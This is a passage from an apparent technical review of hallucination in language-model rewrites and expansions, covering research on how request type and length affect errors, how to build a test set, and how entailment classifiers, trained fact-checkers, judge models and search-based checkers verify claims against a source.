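A model can also run out of reliable material. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. In the biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it will have roughly 8.6 times as many errors. Most of that increase comes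 from the number of facts, and the rest comes from the higher error rate.

To find out why reliability fell, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. Splitting the text raised accuracy by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, depending on the pair of topics. The amount of earlier text made almost no difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% correct whether it followed a short section or a long one. This suggests that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then moves on to less reliable ones. The biographies had no source text, but a model expanding a 40-word note to 500 words should run out of reliable facts even sooner.

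Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested answered the same questions more accurately one at a time than in groups of five. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that three models could repeatedly answer a question correctly, then get it wrong after a harmless change to the prompt.

### Rewarding a guess over a blank

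*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training produces errors and that the usual ways of grading models then preserve them. The mathematical part concerns base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet trained as assistants.

The argument links generating text to the task of telling valid statements from errors. Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random picks from E. To use the model as a classifier, label an item "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, and err_test is its error rate as a classifier, then

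err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and those outputs' share of the training distribution. It is usually small after standard training, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's fit.

The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so accepting many errors means generating many. If the classifier rejects many valid statements, outputs below the threshold make up a large share of the training distribution, and the model must give them the same total probability to within δ. The valid outputs below the threshold have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors make up the rest of that total.

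A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If, hypothetically, the model misclassified 20% of the test items and δ were 1%, at least 38% of its answers would be errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

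A finished product can still avoid hallucination, for example by looking up answers in a database and outputting "I don't know" when it finds none. Further training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests reward guessing instead. When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns zero, guessing has a higher expected score than leaving a blank. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

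"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering gives a higher average score than leaving a blank only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues' argument may explain why open-ended requests would produce more errors than constrained ones, though they did not compare the two. Expanding a text often calls for details that the source doesn't give, which correcting it seldom does. A grader who likes specific detail and doesn't check the manager's note may prefer the article with "48 hours" to one that omits the timing. In their bound, an output with a single falsehood counts as an error, so a longer text has more chances to count as one because it contains more claims.

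### Carrying an early error forward

Each new token depends on the output so far, so an early mistake can affect what follows. If an article based on the clinic note begins with "one clinic", later sentences may well refer to "the clinic" and its staff.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing a birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and accuracy across everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

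Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a much stronger effect in a mechanical task. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The researchers corrupted or repaired letters that the model had already written, then had it generate a later letter again. Corruption made the later letter less likely to be right, and this effect was larger than the improvement from repairs. The accuracy of the whole preceding output mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it appeared within the first 67 letters.

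These results may be compatible. A wrong birth date has little to do with which films an actor made, while a run of wrong letters may lead the model to continue the wrong pattern. Rewritten prose probably falls in between. Annotators can link an error to the earlier one it follows from, so that the tester can report both the total number of errors and the number of independent ones.

### Interpreting unclear input without asking

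The clinic note says that staff "found it slow". This could mean that the system took a long time to load or that booking an appointment took too many steps. Correcting the note's grammar doesn't require choosing between these meanings, but expanding the note to explain the complaint does, and the manager may not notice the choice.

Research on search engines offers some indirect evidence. *Query expansion* adds related terms to a search so it finds more of the relevant documents, and language models can write those terms. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) reports that the method works less well when the model is unfamiliar with the subject. In most of the collections tested, highly ambiguous queries also found a smaller share of the relevant documents. The model may write terms for only one meaning of the query, so the search misses documents about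 the others. The survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several methods reduce this drift from the user's intent, but none eliminates it. These studies measure which documents a search finds, not how many false claims a model writes.

The physicians' replies give more direct evidence about short input. Every model that Luo and colleagues tested added proportionally more facts to short replies than to long ones. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at all lengths, so a model can expand a short text without inventing much more.

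### Errors that are harder to label

The claim about labelling is plausible, but the evidence for it is the least controlled. An annotator checking a correction can compare two nearly identical texts, while one checking an expansion must also judge each addition. Annotators in You and Guo's study agreed only moderately when separating explanations from simplifications, but the study did not compare the same sources under different requests.

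A proper test would give the same annotators a correction and an expansion of each source and compare how often they agree on each type. Until someone runs one, a measured difference in error rates could come partly from the labelling. Annotators might miss errors in a long article, which would make expansion look safer than it is, or mark harmless background as invented, which would make it look riskier.

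### How much depends on the request

The choice of request can have a large effect on test results. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some were for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others were for a software package that did not exist. The models fabricated an answer 54% of the time and refused 31%. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model.

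Those percentages depend on the requests and models in the sample. Eleven of the requests fooled every model and ten fooled none, and a more uniform set would have explained less of the variation. The requests were also specific. In one, the user needed "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package, to load settings from a file, and 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest model supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. The study is therefore good evidence that the request affects whether a model makes an error, but not that open-endedness is the reason.

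The wording of the request also mattered. Requests for an example for "our internal docs" led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 43% or 44% for requests worded as a learner's question or a casual one. Each request appeared in only one of these forms, so the wordings were compared on different tasks, but their order stayed the same after adjusting for the type of task.

Tighter constraints can also produce errors. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computing topics. Much of the well-known work on these topics appeared at conferences, which made the restriction to journals hard to satisfy. The prompt also required every field to be filled in, so the models could not leave blanks. Niimi ran each model with extended reasoning and with little or none:

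| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models broke the rule less often but distorted more real papers. In one case, a model added a journal title, an issue number and page numbers to the record of a conference paper. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini. However, GPT-5.2 produced 166 fully accurate records out of 250 with reasoning, compared with 140 without it.

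Niimi did not include a condition without the journal rule, so the experiment can't show that the rule increased errors overall. It does show that a narrow request can still produce errors. Correcting grammar and turning the clinic note into a report with "exactly three statistics" are both narrow requests. The source supplies what the model needs to correct grammar, but the note doesn't contain three statistics about the results.

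Inventing material when the prompt allows it is also different from hallucinating. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks and scored each response for imagination and hallucination. On all 55 tasks with enough variation to compare, models with higher imagination scores hallucinated less. The imagination score rewards only invention that the prompt supports, which may explain part of this relationship, although the relationship held under several statistical controls. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show how a more open-ended request affects a single model.

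*Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) varied the request while keeping its length nearly constant. One prompt asked for a scientific prediction method that fused the periodic table with tarot, and the other asked for a comparison of the two. The fusion prompt led to higher hallucination scores, but the test used a handful of responses and a single judge model. Asking for a science of tarot is also more likely to produce nonsense than an ordinary request to expand text.

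Longer outputs almost automatically contain more errors, and the biography experiment confirms that each claim also becomes less reliable as length increases. The medical edits and the grouped questions add controlled evidence that other changes to a request can lower the reliability of each claim. But none of these experiments counted unsupported claims across the whole range of requests, from correction to expansion, on the same sources. Abdulhai and colleagues varied the type of request on the same essays, but they measured how much the meaning changed.

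### Building a test set

A tester can run the missing experiment on a small scale. The core of the test set should be the same sources under requests of rising freedom, with fixed lengths. For the clinic note, the requests could be:

| Request | Length of output |
|---|---|
| Correct the grammar and change nothing else | Same as the note |
| Reword the note | Same as the note |
| Summarise the note | 20 words |
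| Expand the note using only what it says | 60 words |
| Expand the note and add useful background | 60 words |
| Expand the note and add useful background | 300 words |

The two 60-word requests differ only in how much freedom they give the model, and the two requests for background differ only in length. The source must contain enough material for the restricted expansion, or the model can't meet the request without inventing details. Models don't always produce the requested length, so the tester should check word counts and report how many outputs miss the target.

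The sources should include short notes as well as longer documents, with hedges, numbers, names and opinions that a rewrite could change. Unpublished texts are best, because a model may have seen a published one in training. Adding new sources is usually better than rerunning the same ones, because outputs from one source tend to share its difficulties. For the same reason, a confidence interval for the error rate should come from resampling whole sources, not individual claims. If a request produces no errors on 60 sources, the true rate could still be nearly 5% of outputs, at the 95% confidence level.

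Some sources should deliberately omit a detail the request needs. For example, the tester could ask for a notice telling patients when their reminders will arrive, and supply two versions of the note, one with the time and one without. If the model states a time when given the second version, it has invented it, and an annotator can see this without checking any facts. The model could instead leave a placeholder, omit the time or ask the manager. The version with the time is a control, because a model that always leaves a placeholder would fail it. Dasu and colleagues used 91 controls of this kind, each a small edit that made an impossible request possible.

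Many models invent information that the source text lacks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests with questions that the supplied document could not answer. Even at each model's best settings and with the shortest documents, 17 of 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of these questions, although the best model did so only 1.2% of the time. A tester should also include gaps that the request doesn't point to, such as the missing reminder time when the request is simply "make this longer", because a direct question may make the absence easier to detect. The test texts should also contain ambiguous phrases like "found it slow".

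The last part of the set should be real user requests, collected with permission and kept as people typed them. Requests like "fix this" or "longer pls" give the model less guidance than a tester's careful instruction. The tester should report results for these requests separately, because their source texts differ and so they can't show why one kind of request produces more errors than another. They also show what mix of requests the system receives, which affects its overall error rate. If 3% of corrections and 40% of expansions contain an error, a product with 70% corrections and 30% expansions will have errors in about 14% of its outputs. With the proportions reversed, the same model will have errors in about 29%.

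## Checking a rewrite against its source

People can check every claim in an output by hand, but this is slow. Automatic checkers follow roughly the same steps as a careful annotator:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. Find the part of the source that bears on each claim.
3. Decide whether that part supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the source is a slightly longer version of the report on the 40-patient trial (the texts and scores here are invented):

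> (1) In our trial of 40 patients, the drug may have reduced pain in some. (2) Two patients reported nausea. (3) They stopped taking it after a week.

A model paraphrases it like this:

> In our 12-week trial of 40 patients, the drug reduced pain in some. Two patients reported nausea and stopped taking the drug after a week.

The paraphrase contains five claims. The checker compares each one with each source sentence and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the sentence entails the claim:

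| Claim in the paraphrase | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial had 40 patients | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The drug reduced pain in some patients | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Two patients reported nausea | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| The two patients with nausea stopped taking the drug after a week | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

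The highest score in each row marks the most relevant sentence, and the checker uses that score to accept or reject the claim. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly rejects the 12 weeks and the unhedged claim about pain. It wrongly rejects the last claim, which the source supports only when sentences 2 and 3 are taken together, because "they" refers to the patients with nausea. With both sentences as input, the score might rise to 0.93.

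Three of the five claims (60%) are then supported. Averaging the highest scores instead gives 0.66. A strict rule that rejects any output with an unsupported claim would reject this one. The strict rule suits corrections and paraphrases, while the share of supported claims is more useful for comparing systems. The average is the hardest to interpret, because four claims at 0.97 and one invented claim at 0.05 would average 0.79.

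### Splitting without changing the meaning

Splitting the paraphrase into claims can introduce errors. If the paraphrase had kept "may have reduced" but the splitting model wrote the claim as "the drug reduced pain", the checker would report an error that the paraphrase does not contain. If the tester also splits the source into facts and that split drops the hedge, an unhedged claim in the output will match an unhedged fact, and the checker will miss the change.

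A checker can also miss errors involving pronouns. Suppose the paraphrase reads, "The drug may have reduced pain in some patients. They stopped taking it after a week." "They" now refers to the patients whose pain may have fallen, not the two with nausea. If the second sentence is left unchanged when the paraphrase is split into claims, it matches sentence 3 of the source word for word, and almost any checker will accept it.

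*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge whether a claim has enough context by adding all the available context and checking whether the verdict changes. In their example, a podcast episode about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly call the claim false.

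Claimify, a method for splitting text into claims, uses a language model in three stages. The model first removes unverifiable content, then resolves ambiguous references from the surrounding text, and finally splits what is left into claims. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar label, "Cannot be decontextualized".

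These methods are designed for fact-checking, so anyone using them to test rewrites should make two changes. The first is to keep opinions. Claimify discards them, and the splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) cover only objective statements, so "I found the trial badly run" would be removed before anyone could check whether the rewrite had preserved it. The second is to have a person review ambiguous sentences instead of excluding them from the test, because the rewrite may have introduced the ambiguity.

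Claims can be split too finely. The instructions in *CLATTER* (2025) include an example answer that splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". Under its rule, a claim fails if the source contradicts or does not support even one of its parts, so one badly split part can make a correct claim fail. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can be reduced to "California exists". Trivial claims also inflate the score. Adding "the trial had patients" and "there was a drug" to the five trial claims above would raise the supported share from 60% to 71%.

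*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims: each claim makes at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the sentence, every named person or thing survives, and no two claims are near-repeats. It gives every splitting model the same instructions, because separate instructions for each model had produced differences of up to 0.14 in a score that runs from 0 to 1. A tester comparing two rewriting systems should use the same splitting model and instructions for both.

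Splitting text into separate claims may not make the verdicts much more accurate. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 either split or decontextualise the claims in 12 sets of test data before passing them to ten detectors. Neither step changed any detector's average score by more than half a point out of 100. Splitting might help more with whole articles, since the test items were already claims. It is still necessary for locating errors and calculating an error rate per claim.

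### Choosing a checker

Four kinds of checker can carry out the third step:

| Checker | Cost | When to choose it | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Lowest | Screening large numbers of short paraphrases | Support spread over several sentences, lost hedges |
| Question-answering check | Several model runs per claim | Names, numbers and dates | Hedges, emphasis, anything the questions leave out |
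| Small trained fact-checker | Low, but needs a graphics processor | Routine checks of summaries and other text based on documents | Kinds of error that its training data lacked |
| Judge model with a rubric | Highest | Changes of strength or attribution, and naming the type of error | Errors that its instructions describe vaguely |

Grammar corrections are simpler to check. A file-comparison program can list the changed words, and a person or a judge model then needs to look only at those. For the clinic note, the list would have two items, the change from "prefers" to "prefer" and the deletion of "perhaps".

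### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts with human labels. It takes a *premise* (here, part of the source) and a *hypothesis* (the claim), and usually outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*. Neutral means that the premise neither supports nor rules out the hypothesis. If the premise doesn't mention how long a trial lasted, the claim "the trial lasted 12 weeks" might score 0.03 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.95 for neutral. A high contradiction score suggests an intrinsic hallucination, and a high neutral score suggests an extrinsic one.

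Early classifiers learned mainly from pairs of short texts and worked poorly on long documents. SummaC, a method from 2022, compares every source sentence with every output sentence, much as in the table for the drug trial. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j, and the output has m sentences, the simplest version calculates

score = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

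A five-sentence summary of a 50-sentence report needs 250 comparisons, but each is quick. The weakness of taking the maximum score is that it assumes one source sentence is enough to support each output sentence. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) splits the source into 100-word chunks that overlap by 50 words and keeps the highest score from any chunk. This would keep the two sentences about nausea together, but would still separate facts from opposite ends of a report.

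Scoring sentence pairs with a general-purpose entailment classifier is now mostly a baseline. Newer systems train the classifier further on examples of the errors they need to find, or use a larger model. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the older approach with a prompted GPT-4o on 80 claims they had labelled. The classifier disagreed with their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while GPT-4o disagreed on 5.

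### A test on paraphrases

Entailment classifiers did much better on HalluciGen, the paraphrase and translation test that Gogoulou and colleagues used. Each item has a source sentence and two rewrites, and the detector has to pick the one rewrite that contains a hallucination. To build the paraphrase items, two language models paraphrased the source sentences, and annotators decided whether each paraphrase was a hallucination. Their agreement in English was high (alpha = 0.90). If a paraphrase wasn't a hallucination, an annotator wrote a faulty version by hand.

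The faulty rewrites fall into eleven types:

| Type | English items | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 11 | Three extra rivers join a list of rivers |
| Named entity | 9 | "Agenda 2000" becomes "Agenda 2030" |
| Number | 9 | Three years become thirty |
| Conversion | 3 | 15 million euros become 15 million dollars |
| Date | 5 | 1,700,000 jobs in 1998 become 1,998,000 jobs in 1700 |
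| Gender | 3 | "Mr" becomes "Mrs" |
| Pronoun | 11 | Questions "you" raised become questions "we" raised |
| Antonym | 16 | A population that fell has "gone up" |
| Tense | 4 | A change still under way is complete |
| Negation | 14 | An agenda that had gone out "hasn't" |
| Natural | 33 | A model's own error that fits no other type |

Gogoulou and colleagues report results as F1, which combines two measures. For a detector, *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags. Then

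F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Guessing would score about 0.5 here. On the English paraphrases, a multilingual entailment classifier scored 0.90. Llama-3-70B, the best of the language models, averaged 0.86 over six prompts, but both it and its smaller version depended heavily on the wording:

| What the prompt asked for | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The "hallucination", with a definition | 0.84 | 0.43 |
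| The same, addressed to "an AI judge" | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The "hallucination", with no definition | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| The rewrite that contradicts the source | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| The rewrite that supports the source | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| The bad paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The prompt that worked best for both asked which rewrite was supported, and the other was counted as the model's choice of hallucination. Some low scores reflect unusable answers more than poor judgement. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, often answered that both rewrites were hallucinations, or that neither was, and scored below a smaller Mixtral model. In Swedish, the classifier scored 0.92 and beat every language model on every prompt. In translation, however, one of the two strongest language models beat the classifier in three of the four directions.

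Entailment classifiers would probably do worse in practice than these results suggest. A classifier only has to score the faithful rewrite higher than the other one. Scores of 0.3 for the faithful rewrite and 0.1 for the other count as correct, but a tester with a threshold of 0.5 would reject both. People also wrote many of the errors by hand, and most of the error types are obvious. No type covers lost hedges, and omissions don't count as errors. The language models are also old, so HalluciGen better supports including a low-compute classifier in a comparison than choosing one over a current judge model.

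### Question-answering checks

This kind of checker writes questions based on the output, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. For the drug trial, the answer to "How many patients took part?" is "40" in both the source and the paraphrase. "How long did the trial last?" can be answered from the paraphrase ("12 weeks") but not from the source, which reveals the invented detail. The answer to "What did the drug reduce?" is "pain" in both, so the checker misses the dropped "may have" unless another question asks how certain the result is. A badly written question or a wrong answer can also look like an error in the output.

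Question-answering checks were prominent in research on summaries in the early 2020s. Trained fact-checkers and judge models, which assess a claim directly, have since largely replaced them, but some specialised tools still use question answering. You and Guo designed one for plain-language medical summaries that also retrieves background material, so it can check explanations missing from the original abstract.

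### Small trained fact-checkers

A model trained for fact-checking takes a whole document and one claim and outputs whether the document supports the claim. MiniCheck (2024), for instance, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 35,000 examples created with a much larger model. Si and colleagues describe it as comparable to GPT-4o.

Their own detector, FaithLens, appeared in December 2025 and also explains its verdicts. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a label for each public training example. The researchers then removed an example if DeepSeek's label disagreed with the existing one, if the explanation did not make Llama more confident in the correct label, or if the example failed to help Llama with at least half of a varied set of other examples. This left 28,000 of the 52,000 examples.

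After training on the filtered examples, the model was trained with reinforcement learning. It produced several answers to the same problem, and training favoured those with the highest rewards. An answer earned one point for the correct label, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led a copy of Llama without the special training to the correct label. The third point scored explanations without human graders.

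The 12 test tasks cover summaries, dialogue, answers based on retrieved documents and claims that require several steps of reasoning. The scores are *macro-F1*, which is the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones, here out of 100:

| Detector | Average score | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | Not given |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
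| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

Llama scored 56.3 before the training. FaithLens scored 81.2 when trained without the filtering and 82.6 when trained without the reinforcement learning, so both steps mattered. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and which model is better depends on the task. GPT-5.2 was ahead on one set of news summaries (87.9 to 84.9), and FaithLens on another (79.0 to 72.7). FaithLens is much cheaper, though. At these prices, checking an article with sixty claims costs about half a cent with FaithLens and 77 cents with GPT-5.2, and longer documents would cost more.

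None of FaithLens's tasks involves paraphrasing or grammar correction, which is its main gap for someone testing a rewriting tool. It also gives only two labels, so a claim that contradicts the source gets the same label as one that adds to it, and the tester has to read the explanation to tell them apart. People who compared 120 of its explanations with GPT-4o's found them more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but an informative explanation can still be wrong.

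### Judge models with a rubric

A judge model can make distinctions that a two-label detector can't, if the rubric states them. Marturi and Elwazzan used Llama-3.3-70B to score each simplified sentence from 0 to 1 on four faults: spurious content, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. NLPCC's *Task Guidelines*, for a 2026 competition on scientific reporting, assign each sentence a single label from a set that includes unsupported causal claims. That label would fit the grammar correction of the clinic note, which turned a guess about text reminders into a stated cause.

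*DETECT* (2025), which evaluates simplified German texts, identifies several problems in an existing rubric. The rubric defined "simplicity" vaguely and rated simplicity, meaning and fluency together on a single scale, as if they improved together. In practice, making a text simpler often costs some of its meaning. The revised method gives each a separate score from 0 to 100. If MP is meaning preservation, S is simplicity and F is fluency, then the overall score is the lowest of the three if any is below 25, and otherwise

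0.4 × MP + 0.4 × S + 0.2 × F

The cut-off stops a fluent text with a completely different meaning from scoring well. But a text just above the cut-off, with 30 for meaning and 100 for both simplicity and fluency, still gets an overall score of 72. Anyone testing for meaning change should therefore report the meaning score separately. The meaning score also correlated best in DETECT's evaluation, while fluency correlated worst.

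For rewrites, the annotators' guidelines can serve as the rubric. The judge should receive the claim, the whole output and the whole source (or a large part of it), so that it can resolve pronouns. Requiring the judge to quote the source for every "supported" verdict also helps, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. A person still has to check whether they support the claim. Letting the model reason before it answers may be worth the extra cost. In Si and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without it, and the cost of 1,200 checks rose from $0.80 to $1.20.

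### Tests on simplified text

SimpleText, a yearly research competition on simplifying scientific writing, has tested several of these checkers on the same set of simplifications, produced by systems entered in earlier years. Some were badly wrong. The simplified version of one abstract about enlarging digital images included the sentence "Our methods are designed to help people with mental health problems". Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that a model given a single sentence may simplify it and then add text that could plausibly come next.

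The first task in 2025 was to find "spurious" sentences. The table shows results for detectors that had access to the source. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen spurious sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Marking every sentence as spurious | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Classifier trained on source and output together | 0.99 | 0.95 |
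| Llama-3.3-70B as judge | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| General-purpose entailment classifier | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The first row is calculated for a hypothetical program that flags every sentence. About 90% of the test sentences were labelled "spurious", so this program would beat both judge models on F1. A more serious problem is that the labels were assigned automatically, and a sentence was marked as spurious if more than 10% of its tokens did not align with the source. This rule marks a faithful paraphrase in new words as spurious but accepts "the drug reduced pain in some" because every word of it appears in the source. The trained classifier could learn the rule from thousands of examples. The entailment classifier and the judges had no such training, and some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct judgements about meaning.

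The second task is more informative because people labelled its 2,659 test sentences. Scores were much lower on this task. The best system reached an F1 of 0.76 at recognising error-free sentences, but only 0.30 for the group of errors that includes hallucinations and topic shifts. GPT-4o scored 0.68 and 0.25. Vendeville and colleagues suggest that detectors filter out the error-free sentences and people review the rest. That would save work, but at these scores the filter would also pass some faulty sentences.

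Marturi and Elwazzan also found that SARI, a standard simplification score based on word overlap with human-written versions, hardly responds to additions. One of their systems had extra material at the end of 538 of its 666 documents, by an approximate count, yet its SARI score was among the highest in the comparison. After they had a language model revise each output to remove anything the source did not support, 504 documents still had extra material.

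The 2026 competition used five error types: leaked instructions, ungrounded additions, grounded additions, repetition and failed outputs. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, trained an entailment classifier on 350,000 labelled pairs of a simplified sentence and the most relevant source sentence. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 for whole documents, just behind the leading team's 0.82. It had scored 0.92 on the development data, which suggests that a detector may score lower on new outputs than on familiar data.

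Condrey also found that errors tended to cluster near the end of a text and that one error was often followed by more. Testers who read only the opening paragraphs of long outputs could miss many errors. The pattern may be weaker in ordinary rewrites, since the five error types include malfunctions, such as repetition, that naturally continue once they start. None of the five types specifically covers a claim that became stronger or broader when it was restated.

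The language models in HalluciGen and in the 2025 SimpleText results are at least two generations old, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the newest models judge rewrites. Neither test includes grammar corrections or requests to expand a text, so a tester choosing a judge for those tasks will need a sample of their own outputs with human labels.

### Why the check breaks down for expansions

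Suppose the researcher asks for a longer version of the drug report, and the model adds two sentences. One explains that trials usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it. The other says the trial lasted 12 weeks. The source supports neither, so an entailment classifier would probably label both as neutral, and FaithLens would probably label both as hallucinated. Moving the threshold can't reliably separate them, because the score measures support from the source, which both lack.

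If an expansion restates five claims from its source and adds 45, the source supports about 10% of its claims, whether the additions are accurate background or invented results. This share then mostly measures how much the model added, even though the user asked for additions. In tests on machine-written medical summaries, You and Guo found that existing metrics were also not sensitive to whether the added information was true.

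The source check still works for the five restated claims, and it can catch additions that contradict the source. The remaining additions need to be sorted by subject. The 12-week figure is about the researcher's own trial, so it counts as an error. The sentence about pain ratings may be welcome, but it can only be confirmed with evidence from outside the report.

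## Checking added content that the source does not settle

When the source neither supports nor contradicts an addition, such as the sentence about pain ratings in the expanded drug report, a checker can either look for evidence in other sources or estimate the model's confidence in the added text.

### Looking up one claim

Suppose a checker has extracted the claim "Trials usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it". It then goes through four steps:

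1. *Query.* A language model turns the claim into a search, such as "how clinical trials measure pain".
2. *Retrieval.* A search engine returns a few pages or extracts. Some checkers search a fixed collection instead, such as Wikipedia.
3. *Verdict.* A model reads the extracts next to the claim and labels it supported or unsupported. An extract that describes patient ratings as the standard method would support this claim. An extract about a single trial that used them would not, because of the word "usually".
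4. *Aggregation.* The checker combines the verdicts on all the claims, normally as the share supported.

The third step is the same entailment check as before, except that the premise is now whatever the search found. An "unsupported" verdict can therefore mean that the claim is false or that the search missed the right page. A relevant page can also mislead the checker. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Pages about the prize mention both the 1921 award and its presentation in 1922, so a model can easily pick the wrong year.

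### From FActScore to trained checkers

FActScore (2023) established this way of scoring long texts. It splits a text into short facts and reports the fraction that a trusted source supports. *IUQ* (2026) describes an adapted version that fetches the Wikipedia article on the topic and splits it into passages. This version uses embeddings to find the passages closest to each claim, then has GPT-4o label the claim correct or incorrect. It suits biographies, which have one obvious article to check. But an expansion of the clinic note might mention text messaging, staff training and patients' age, and no single article covers all of them.

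SAFE (2024) replaced the fixed article with Google searches. It needs up to 13 calls per claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check that it is relevant, five to write queries, five to run them, and one for the verdict. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. Two systems from 2025 tried to reduce the work. FIRE stops searching once it can decide a claim, and VeriFastScore collects evidence for each sentence before a trained model extracts and judges the claims in one pass. A third, FaStFact, skips the search when the model is already confident, and reads longer stretches of each document because short search extracts often lack the needed detail, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

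EAVer, from September 2026, is a small model trained to run the whole process. It groups claims about the same person, thing or event. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search and keeps a short summary of the evidence for related claims. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 demonstrations, selected from a larger set that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

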